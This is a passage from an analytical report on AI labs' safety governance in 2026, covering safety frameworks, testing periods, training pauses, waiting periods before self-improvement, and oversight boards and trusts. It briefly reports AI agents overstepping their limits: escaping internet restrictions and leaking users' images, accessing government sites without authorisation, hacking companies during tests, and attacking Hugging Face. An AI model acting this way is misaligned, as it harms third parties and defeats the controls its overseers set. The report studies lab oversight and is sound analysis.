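| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F |

The existential safety grade is the most relevant to catastrophic-risk teams. It covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its controls on internal use, its technical research and its support for outside researchers. The industry as a whole scored lowest on it. Reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind some credit for their research but found no explicit strategy at any of them. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

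In the survey, OpenAI said that outside groups had finished their safety tests only after many of its own teams were already using the model, while Meta said its outside tests came first.

The grades, however, measure what outsiders can see. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and can't easily tell poor safety from poor disclosure. The grades leave out spending on the security of model weights, because labs rarely publish it, and may undervalue safety culture. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Answering it is one of the indicators, so a company that does careful work but doesn't respond loses credit. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit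 how it develops models.

The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement the institute organised in support of the ban. Someone who opposes the ban could reasonably ignore that indicator. The large gap between Anthropic and xAI would probably remain after such changes, but the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind might not. The evidence also predates the Hugging Face incident, the changes to Preparedness and the dismissals, so OpenAI's C reflects none of them.

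### Commercial pressure, conflict or reorganisation

Commercial pressure is the most obvious explanation for OpenAI's history. Leike blamed the company's focus on products in 2024, OpenAI linked the 2026 changes to its planned listing, and Balesni said the company fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. This explanation also fits the multitask problem, since work that investors can't measure is easier to cut. But OpenAI's streamlining also ended Sora, its video app, and the "code red" had delayed several commercial projects. Since the summer, the company has paid for extra monitoring and paused some training, which a lab that simply sacrificed safety for revenue would have avoided.

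Internal conflict explains some of the timing better than competition does. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, and he returned within days after nearly all the staff demanded it. Sutskever had taken part in the removal, and Transformer counted eight departures of safety-minded staff in the months that followed. Altman has since said that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. The conflict was partly about commerce, so the two explanations overlap. But if competition alone closed these teams, similar closures should be common at Anthropic, which faces many of the same pressures. Instead, Leike now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, so some of the expertise OpenAI lost moved to a rival, where it may still reduce overall AI risk.

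Ordinary reorganisation probably explains more of the changes to safety teams and budgets than critics allow. OpenAI has grown very quickly, and Business Insider counted twelve executives who left in 2026, many of them from commercial roles. Some researchers have also become less worried. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. A lab whose leaders became less worried in the same way might shrink a long-term safety team without market pressure.

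The evidence for each explanation varies by episode. For Superalignment, there is good evidence of both a broken promise of resources and a split among the leaders. For Preparedness, reorganisation is the best-supported explanation, and the listing may explain its timing. The reason for the October dismissals remains unknown.

Comparisons between labs also need care, because a lab that never created a safety team cannot be counted as closing one. OpenAI announced its teams, named their leaders and made a numerical promise, so outsiders could notice when each of these changed. xAI has announced much less, so similar changes there would be harder to notice.

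## Promises to stop and decisions to delay under competition

A safety team can find a danger, but a lab's executives decide whether to stop because of it. Labs have tried to settle that decision in advance by publishing safety frameworks. Several have qualified their promises because of competition. Yet in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training and withheld models.

### How a framework binds a lab

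To write a framework, a lab names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and decides which test results would show that a model has it. It also lists the safeguards such a model needs. If a new model has the capability and the safeguards aren't ready, the lab holds the model back. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

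In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024), who later joined Anthropic, compares early frameworks to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a software company releases and then improves. He thinks labs should publish imperfect commitments and revise them as they learn, because mature risk management could take decades. He suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions.

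A lab can also revise a promise shortly before it would have to keep it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections before it had fully defined the fourth level. Anthropic replied that it had changed the policy in October 2024 and that the current version did define capability thresholds for the fourth level. That version didn't include the detailed warning-sign tests originally promised. The change may have been sensible, and Anthropic had disclosed it in a document linked from its website, but few people relying on the 2023 promise would have found that document.

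California's SB 53 now requires large labs to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic brings in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. The company wrote a "frontier compliance framework" for the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode calls the framework weaker than the policy and says it has no binding provisions on internal deployment, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If he is right, California can enforce only the weaker document.

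### Clauses about rivals

A promise to stop costs a lab most when its rivals carry on. The main frameworks deal with this in different ways.

| Framework | What it provides |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must announce the change, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. |
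| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Google's use of the measures "may depend on" whether other organisations adopt similar ones. |
| Meta, February 2025 | Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger counts for less if existing tools already make it possible. |
| xAI, August 2025 | xAI sets numerical limits for its own tests, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about weapons. |
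| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. |

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. Version 3.0 went further by removing the promise to pause even if rivals continued.

One argument for such clauses is that a safeguard does less good when an attacker can use someone else's model. Suppose five labs each have a model that could help with a biological attack, and the yearly chance of an attack is 0.1% if all five have safeguards. If one lab drops them, the chance rises to 2%, and each additional lab that does so adds only 0.1 percentage points, because attackers already have what they need. After the first lab drops its safeguards, each of the others can truthfully say that its own make little difference. If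 they all act on this, the risk is 2.4%, and no lab can reduce it much by restoring its safeguards alone.

This reasoning is much weaker for loss of control. Each careless lab adds to the danger, so a rival's carelessness is a poor reason for a lab to be careless too. If each careless lab has an independent 1% chance a year of losing control of a model, the yearly risk is 1% with one such lab and 4.9% with five.

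Anthropic justified version 3.0 more on grounds of speed, arguing that if one lab paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in Futurism. The lab that paused would also be doing safety research on outdated models. Max Tegmark objects that AI companies have stalled regulation for years, helping to create the race they now blame, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. His criticism applies less to Anthropic than to some other companies, since Anthropic supported SB 53.

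If Anthropic would never have kept the old promise under pressure, it is at least being more honest in the new text. But the old promise gave staff and journalists something specific to hold the company to. Under the new one, they would find it much harder to call a decision to keep going a breach.

### Shorter testing periods

Safety frameworks work only if labs have time to run the tests they require. Most of the public evidence that competition shortened testing concerns OpenAI. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the results were in. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful.

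In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. METR said the same month that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model over a relatively short time.

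These reports rely heavily on anonymous staff. Also, a shorter test isn't always worse. Software can run a thousand standard questions in an hour, but time matters more when people are looking for behaviour that nobody has thought to measure, as the GPT-4 tester's account suggests.

The evidence since then is mixed. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra in 2026, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside tests of a model had finished only after many OpenAI teams were using it. But OpenAI and Anthropic now let outside evaluators work inside the company before a release date is set. Labs don't routinely publish how long they test each model, so outsiders can't tell whether the usual period has grown.

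### The pauses and delays of 2026

The decisions to hold back in 2026 differed in what prompted them and in how much outsiders could check.

| Decision | Trigger | Length | Known cost | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | The Hugging Face incident | Two weeks for some training, until August 28 for the largest run | No figure | Mainly OpenAI |
| OpenAI's September pause | New breaches by its agents | Unclear whether it has ended | No figure | Mainly OpenAI |
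| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor safety test results | October release cancelled | Lost sales of a new model | Customers could see that no release came |
| Anthropic's summer training pause | Incidents disclosed in July | Several weeks | No figure | Mainly Anthropic |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases | Inadequate misuse filters | Until the filters improve | No figure | Customers can see releases |
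| Anthropic's pre-training delay | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Part of its lead | Evaluators inside the company |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety during the August pause. The September pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* describes two of the breaches that led to it. In one, an agent in training used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot service, leading to a leak of users' images. The other involved unauthorised access to government websites. OpenAI says the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

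OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse in safety tests, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI spoke of balancing the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Withholding a model that customers were expecting is a considerable sacrifice, but markets sometimes reward it because businesses don't want agents that exceed their instructions.

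*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's summer pause followed two incidents disclosed in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved some teams to security work and required each to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work. Such criteria tie the length of a pause to results instead of a date, though Anthropic itself decided when a team had met them.

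### Anthropic's delay after its listing

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced further delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic moved pre-training from November to January, a six-week delay that some reports described as a delay to a release. It separately paused general releases, with no end date. Anthropic had also limited staff use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

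Anthropic is using the time to strengthen security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number of fixes is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

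Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead. But smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45, on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay may have had little to do with the rise, because the shares had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before and there were rumours that AI had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The rise is still evidence against the idea that a listed lab's share price must fall when it announces a delay.

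Outsiders can't see when pre-training begins, although METR, SecureBio and Accenture might be able to because Anthropic has given them what it calls "employee-like access". Mowshowitz argues that labs haven't delivered all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi). Since Anthropic is now a listed company, shareholders could also sue if Amodei's account proved false.

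### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help develop later ones. Safety research is exempt. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors, and to give people time to study a model before it helps make the next. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* attributes the difference to pressure from investors to keep up with competitors. Amodei says the company may lengthen its wait over time.

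For illustration, suppose the next model would take 120 days to develop with existing tools, and the new model makes this work k times as fast. If the lab waits w days before using the new model, development takes

w + (120 − w)/k

| How much the new model speeds up the work | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 60 days | 67 days | 90 days | 105 days |
| 10 times | 12 days | 25 days | 66 days | 93 days |
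| 100 times | 1 day | 15 days | 61 days | 90 days |

The first row is probably closest to the present. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. At that speed, a 14-day wait delays the next model by only a week. The wait would matter much more if AI took over most of the research, because it would keep new generations at least two weeks apart. Even so, two weeks is a short time to find out whether a model is hiding something.

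Whether a waiting period applies also depends on how the lab defines a new frontier model. If the definition covers only significant advances, the lab could split one large improvement into several small ones and use each immediately.

### Why the labs held back

OpenAI's and Anthropic's restraint could reflect real concern, fear of lawsuits and regulation after visible incidents, or a wish to look responsible to investors.

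A breach alone evidently isn't enough to make a lab slow down. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's first one all followed breaches, and that timing fits a fear of lawsuits and regulation. But Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a security test in May, and Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU. Meta's Muse hacked another company. Google still released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Amodei's proposals.

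According to The Executive Brief, some critics said Anthropic's June proposal for a global pause was cover for its share sale. A wish to reassure investors could also have influenced the company's decision to pause training that summer, when it was preparing to list. That motive is a weaker explanation for the November announcement, because Anthropic had already sold its shares by then.

Anthropic also cares about its reputation with researchers. Amodei writes that he asks candidates who join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. This reputation was under attack in November, and a visible delay was one way to respond. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release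 of its next AI model*, reports that several safety researchers had broken with the company and that a coalition had declared it was not a safe AI lab.

Genuine concern is harder to observe, and it doesn't always lead to restraint. Fortune (2026) reported that Marks, a current Anthropic researcher writing in a personal capacity, said the most senior employees were the most worried, but that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to keep up, but he was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

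The limits on internal use are the hardest to explain as public relations, because customers and investors wouldn't have noticed if Anthropic had left them out. They suggest that its leaders were worried about the model itself. The November delay also helped Amodei argue for legislation just after Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made a safety law more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He presents Anthropic's steps as an example of the principles he wants Congress to adopt. Both concern about the model and self-interest therefore favored the November delay, and outsiders will learn more about Anthropic's motives if it clearly loses customers because of a future delay.

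### Why labs ask for common limits

A lab that slows down alone gives up part of its lead, and in the race models described earlier, its rivals slow down only a little in response. It also has limited information about those rivals. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Labs can't simply agree on a pace, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei has suggested that governments help arrange safety talks and grant limited antitrust exemptions.

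Amodei's proposed law would require labs to assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally. It would also add outside tests and embedded evaluators to the waiting period. The government could block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power for AI research, because it gives labs a reason to make their technology safer.

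OpenAI also supports thresholds, but its essay of November 30 proposed no way of enforcing them, according to Webtekno. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested on November 22 that labs stop at a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. He wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, an indicator of how well a model predicts the next token in a text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

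Exame reports the results as cross-entropy loss, the logarithm of perplexity. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, but doesn't know what they will be. That range is an extrapolation, not his proposed limit.

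On its own, perplexity would be a weak basis for a law. Outsiders can't check results from OpenAI's private code, and other labs use different data. Training after pre-training can also make a model much more capable without changing the original score. Pachocki acknowledges these problems and wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

### The charge that common limits protect incumbents

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies shape rules to serve themselves. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed, judging that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed their warnings. But a sincere company can still ask for rules that happen to favour it.

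Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar charge about the November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that rules for frontier labs would favor companies with large legal teams and keep others out, and that Amodei had ignored the danger of giving officials so much power.

Whether a limit protects incumbents depends on its design. A fixed cost hurts small firms most. If testing and audits cost $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace but 20% of the revenue of a firm earning $1 billion. A ceiling on capability would instead help weaker labs, which could catch up while the leaders had to stop. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would also slow the leader more than its followers. Amodei's proposals include both kinds of rule, so the charge that they protect incumbents is strongest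 against the testing and auditing requirements. Congress could reduce the advantage to incumbents by exempting small developers or helping them pay for tests.

Other critics think the proposals would require too little of the labs. Rep. Greg Casar and Sen. Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. His answer would show how much of his opposition depends on rivals and how much on the benefits he expects from AI.

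### Anthropic's draft federal bill

A leaked draft bill from Anthropic gave the critics better evidence. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law, apparently including states' power to block dangerous AI deployments. He acknowledged the draft had good provisions, but thought it set an extremely high bar for the federal government to stop a model. Mowshowitz, who had also reviewed the draft, wasn't sure passing it would be better than passing nothing.

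Calvin listed the bill among several reasons to doubt Anthropic, along with the company's large compute deals, its spending on automated AI research and its removal of the promise to pause unilaterally. Amodei responded by citing decisions that had required sacrifices from the company, including delaying Mythos, filtering biology questions aggressively, refusing the Pentagon's terms and supporting export controls. Mowshowitz accepts that these were sacrifices but thinks other considerations had compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

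Amodei's November essay takes a different position from the draft as Calvin describes it. He writes that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also opposes weakening liability, so a lab that complied with the law could still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness. A lab mainly trying to protect itself would have good reason to ask for the opposite on both points. The essay commits Anthropic to a public position, but the company's influence on the final wording of a bill will be more informative, because much of that work happens in private.

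### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026 and led an internal research infrastructure team there. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), dated November 26 and updated on December 1, he argues that good intentions can themselves keep a lab racing. If Anthropic's staff believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety that protect its position become easier to justify.

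He thinks this also gives Anthropic a reason to distrust its competitors. The company justifies building frontier models partly by saying that others can't be trusted to lead, so the more charitably its staff view OpenAI, the harder it is for them to defend their own part in the race. Zarkesh believes this distrust has hampered cooperation, and that Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier and pressuring OpenAI and Google.

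Coxon, who spent four months at the company, gives some support for this, saying he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" there about OpenAI and China. The claim that Anthropic has sped up the whole industry is harder to test, since nobody can observe how fast its rivals would have moved without it. Anthropic's distrust may also be partly justified, since OpenAI reportedly failed to give its Superalignment team the compute it had promised.

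Zarkesh credits Anthropic for its recent sacrifices, including delaying pre-training and moving researchers to safety. He also praises OpenAI for publishing its perplexity results, which labs normally guard closely, without any assurance that rivals would do the same, though he notes that OpenAI may expect a perplexity limit to favour its own position. He worries that every possible limit will have real flaws, so a lab can always find a reasonable argument against one that would weaken its competitive position, and may not recognise its own motive for making it.

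## What ethics boards and safety committees can do

One remedy for the problem Zarkesh describes is to have people with less at stake review a lab's decisions. Ethics boards judge a company's conduct on grounds other than profit, and their powers range from giving advice to vetoing decisions.

Technology companies have mostly used four kinds of oversight body. Advisory panels consist of outside experts, and internal review committees consist of employees. Board committees consist of company directors and sometimes have the power to stop a release. A trust can hold special shares that let it elect directors, as at Anthropic.

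*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) discusses jobs such a board could do, including reviewing model releases, checking how a company manages risk and protecting whistleblowers. It finds that the value of each job depends heavily on practical details, such as who appoints the members and whether they can call an emergency meeting. The table gives a rough judgement of the typical case.

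| | Advisory panel | Internal committee | Board committee | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is told | What the company chooses to share | Most things, including internal use | What managers report, plus answers to its questions | Major corporate decisions |
| What it can stop | Nothing directly | Whatever executives let it stop | A release, if it has that power | Nothing directly, but it can replace directors |
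| Who appoints and pays it | The company | The company | Other directors appoint it and the company pays | Trustees choose their successors |
| How fast it can act | Months | Days | Days, if someone alerts it | Weeks or months |
| Whether outsiders learn of its decisions | Sometimes, through reports or resignations | Rarely | Rarely | When directors change |

An outside body can have binding power. The Oversight Board can overrule Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. A separate company runs the board, with money from a trust that Meta funds. Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board whose decisions were binding, and they point out that a company that ignores a binding decision faces, at worst, liability for breaking a contract. Restoring a deleted post costs Meta very little, but a lab expecting billions from a new model might accept that liability unless the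 penalty was also in the billions.

### Outside advisory panels

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. It chose eight members and planned to hold four meetings a year and publish a report on the discussions. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned in protest at the council's setup, and Google closed it about a week after the announcement. Employee pressure can push a lab towards caution, but in this case it ended a body that was meant to encourage caution. Schuett and colleagues suggest that companies let a special committee with enough time and expertise choose an ethics board's first members.

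Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board that lasted three years. Axon's directors appointed the first members. They received up to $15,000 a year ($5,000 plus $5,000 for each of two official meetings), so resigning cost them little. The board had some early influence. In 2019 it advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed.

In June 2022, soon after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop drones with Tasers for use in schools. According to Schuett and colleagues, Axon had not consulted its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon paused the project within days. The resignations probably contributed to the pause, although the plan would have drawn fierce criticism anyway. However, members can apply this kind of pressure only once, and the council that replaced the board gives feedback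 on only a limited number of products.

OpenAI's council on well-being, created in October 2025, has eight outside experts on subjects such as psychology and children's use of technology, and it only advises the company. Some of its advice became public in March 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the members had unanimously opposed a plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that children would get around the age checks. OpenAI had postponed the feature, and later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. Some staff and investors reportedly had doubts too, and OpenAI was cutting side projects at the time, so the council may have had only a small influence on the decision.

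Panels like these are slow. If a body meets twice a year at regular intervals and a problem arises at a random time, the average wait for the next meeting is three months. With four meetings a year, it is about six weeks. By comparison, the agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged their messages within five days.

### Internal review committees

Employees can learn what a company is doing more easily than outsiders can. Google DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, for example, played a key role in deciding how to release AlphaFold, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. Microsoft's committee on AI ethics regularly invites engineers to its working groups. An internal committee can also examine models that the lab never sells and that customers and outside panels may not know exist.

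Schuett and colleagues note that senior managers can disband an internal committee whenever they like, and that its members have less protection if they argue against something the company wants. At a lab, committee members may also own shares whose value depends on the next release.

Other teams may also become less careful because they expect the committee to catch their mistakes. Suppose a testing team finds 90% of serious flaws, so 10% get through. A committee that catches half of those would cut this to 5%. But if the team relaxes and finds only 80%, 10% get through even with the committee, as many as before it was added. The lab can reduce this effect by making clear that the committee only checks the team's work.

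A committee could also receive warnings from staff. Schuett and colleagues imagine an engineer who finds a severe flaw and whose boss threatens to fire her if she speaks up. They suggest an ethics board that employees trust and that can take such cases to the directors. At OpenAI, staff saw agents reaching the internet weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Such a board might have passed the information on, but only if somebody had recognised how serious it was.

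### OpenAI's directors in 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had more formal power than any of these panels or committees. It controlled the company and had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. On November 17, 2023, it fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff campaigned for his return. He returned five days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

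OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but the company couldn't operate without its staff. Many employees held valuable shares, and OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some. Microsoft offered jobs to anyone who left, so the staff could threaten to rebuild the company there. The board also never gave a detailed public explanation, which made it hard for even employees who cared about safety to support its decision.

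The evidence is mixed on whether Altman's dismissal was a fight between safety and profit, as it is often described. A law firm hired by OpenAI to review the dismissal concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. If so, the directors could have stopped the launch but didn't know about it in time.

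### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after closing the Superalignment team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first members, so he helped oversee his own decisions. He left in September, when it became an independent committee of directors that could delay a release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

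The committee's powers gained legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business and reached agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' profits. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, although most of the nonprofit's other directors sit on both.

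These terms could change. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to go public at a good valuation, an observer quoted in Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Investors might then weaken the committee even though they could never outvote it.

The public record doesn't make clear what part the committee played in OpenAI's decisions in 2026, including the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. It may have ordered some of them, approved them or merely heard about them. A veto can influence decisions without being used, because managers may drop a model they expect the committee to reject. But a committee that approves everything would leave the same public record. OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing how many models the committee reviewed, how many it delayed and what conditions it set.

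Power over releases would also have had limited use in July, because most of the agents' activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The committee's broader power to require safeguards might have applied to the tests, but the committee could use that power only if someone told it about the danger.

### How many votes it takes to stop a model

Schuett and colleagues warn that a board can become biased towards inaction if it needs too large a majority to decide anything. Suppose five members judge independently, and each has a 60% chance of objecting to a dangerous model and a 10% chance of objecting to a safe one. If three votes are enough to block a release, the board has about a 68% chance of blocking the dangerous model and a 1% chance of blocking the safe one. If four votes are needed, its chance of blocking the dangerous model falls to about 34%.

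| Votes needed to stop a model | Chance of stopping a dangerous model | Chance of stopping a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99% | 41% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 1% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | Almost 0% |

The first rule looks attractive if a mistake could kill many people, but a lab that lost 41% of its safe releases would probably abolish the committee. A compromise would let any member impose a one-week delay and require three votes for a longer one. Single members would then delay safe models by about three days on average, and the committee would have time to investigate dangerous ones.

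Real board members don't judge independently, since they usually read the same briefing from management. If the briefing leaves out the danger, all five members may miss it, whatever the voting rule.

### Anthropic's trust and its share classes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public. The trust is meant to add that accountability. It has five seats for trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors.

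Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of shares, which separate voting power from ownership.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | None on general matters | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
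| E | Other employees | Limited matters only | No |

Only Anthropic's Class A shares are for sale. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) also compares the share structure with that of the New York Times, where a family trust has long elected most of the directors.

The founders' share keeps 50.1% of the vote however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*), so any four of the seven can decide an ordinary shareholder vote. If the founders can't reach a majority, their votes generally follow those of Class A shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so public investors would effectively decide.

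Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than its founders, elects most of the company's board and receives advance notice of certain major decisions, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, so it can't block a model's release. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it can't dismiss the CEO, Dario Amodei, either. It would have to elect directors who were willing to dismiss him.

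The trust gained its powers in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust, agrees only with qualifications that it really elects a majority. By early October, one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was empty, and that single vacancy ended its appointees' majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that under the rules at that time, before the listing, three directors elected by the trust sat with three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

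The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust elected both of them to the board. thezvi considers the trust a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Neither committee member is an AI researcher, which supports this criticism. But a drug company can't sell a product until regulators accept its trial results, so Narasimhan has more experience than most technology executives of waiting for safety evidence.

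### Who can overrule the trust

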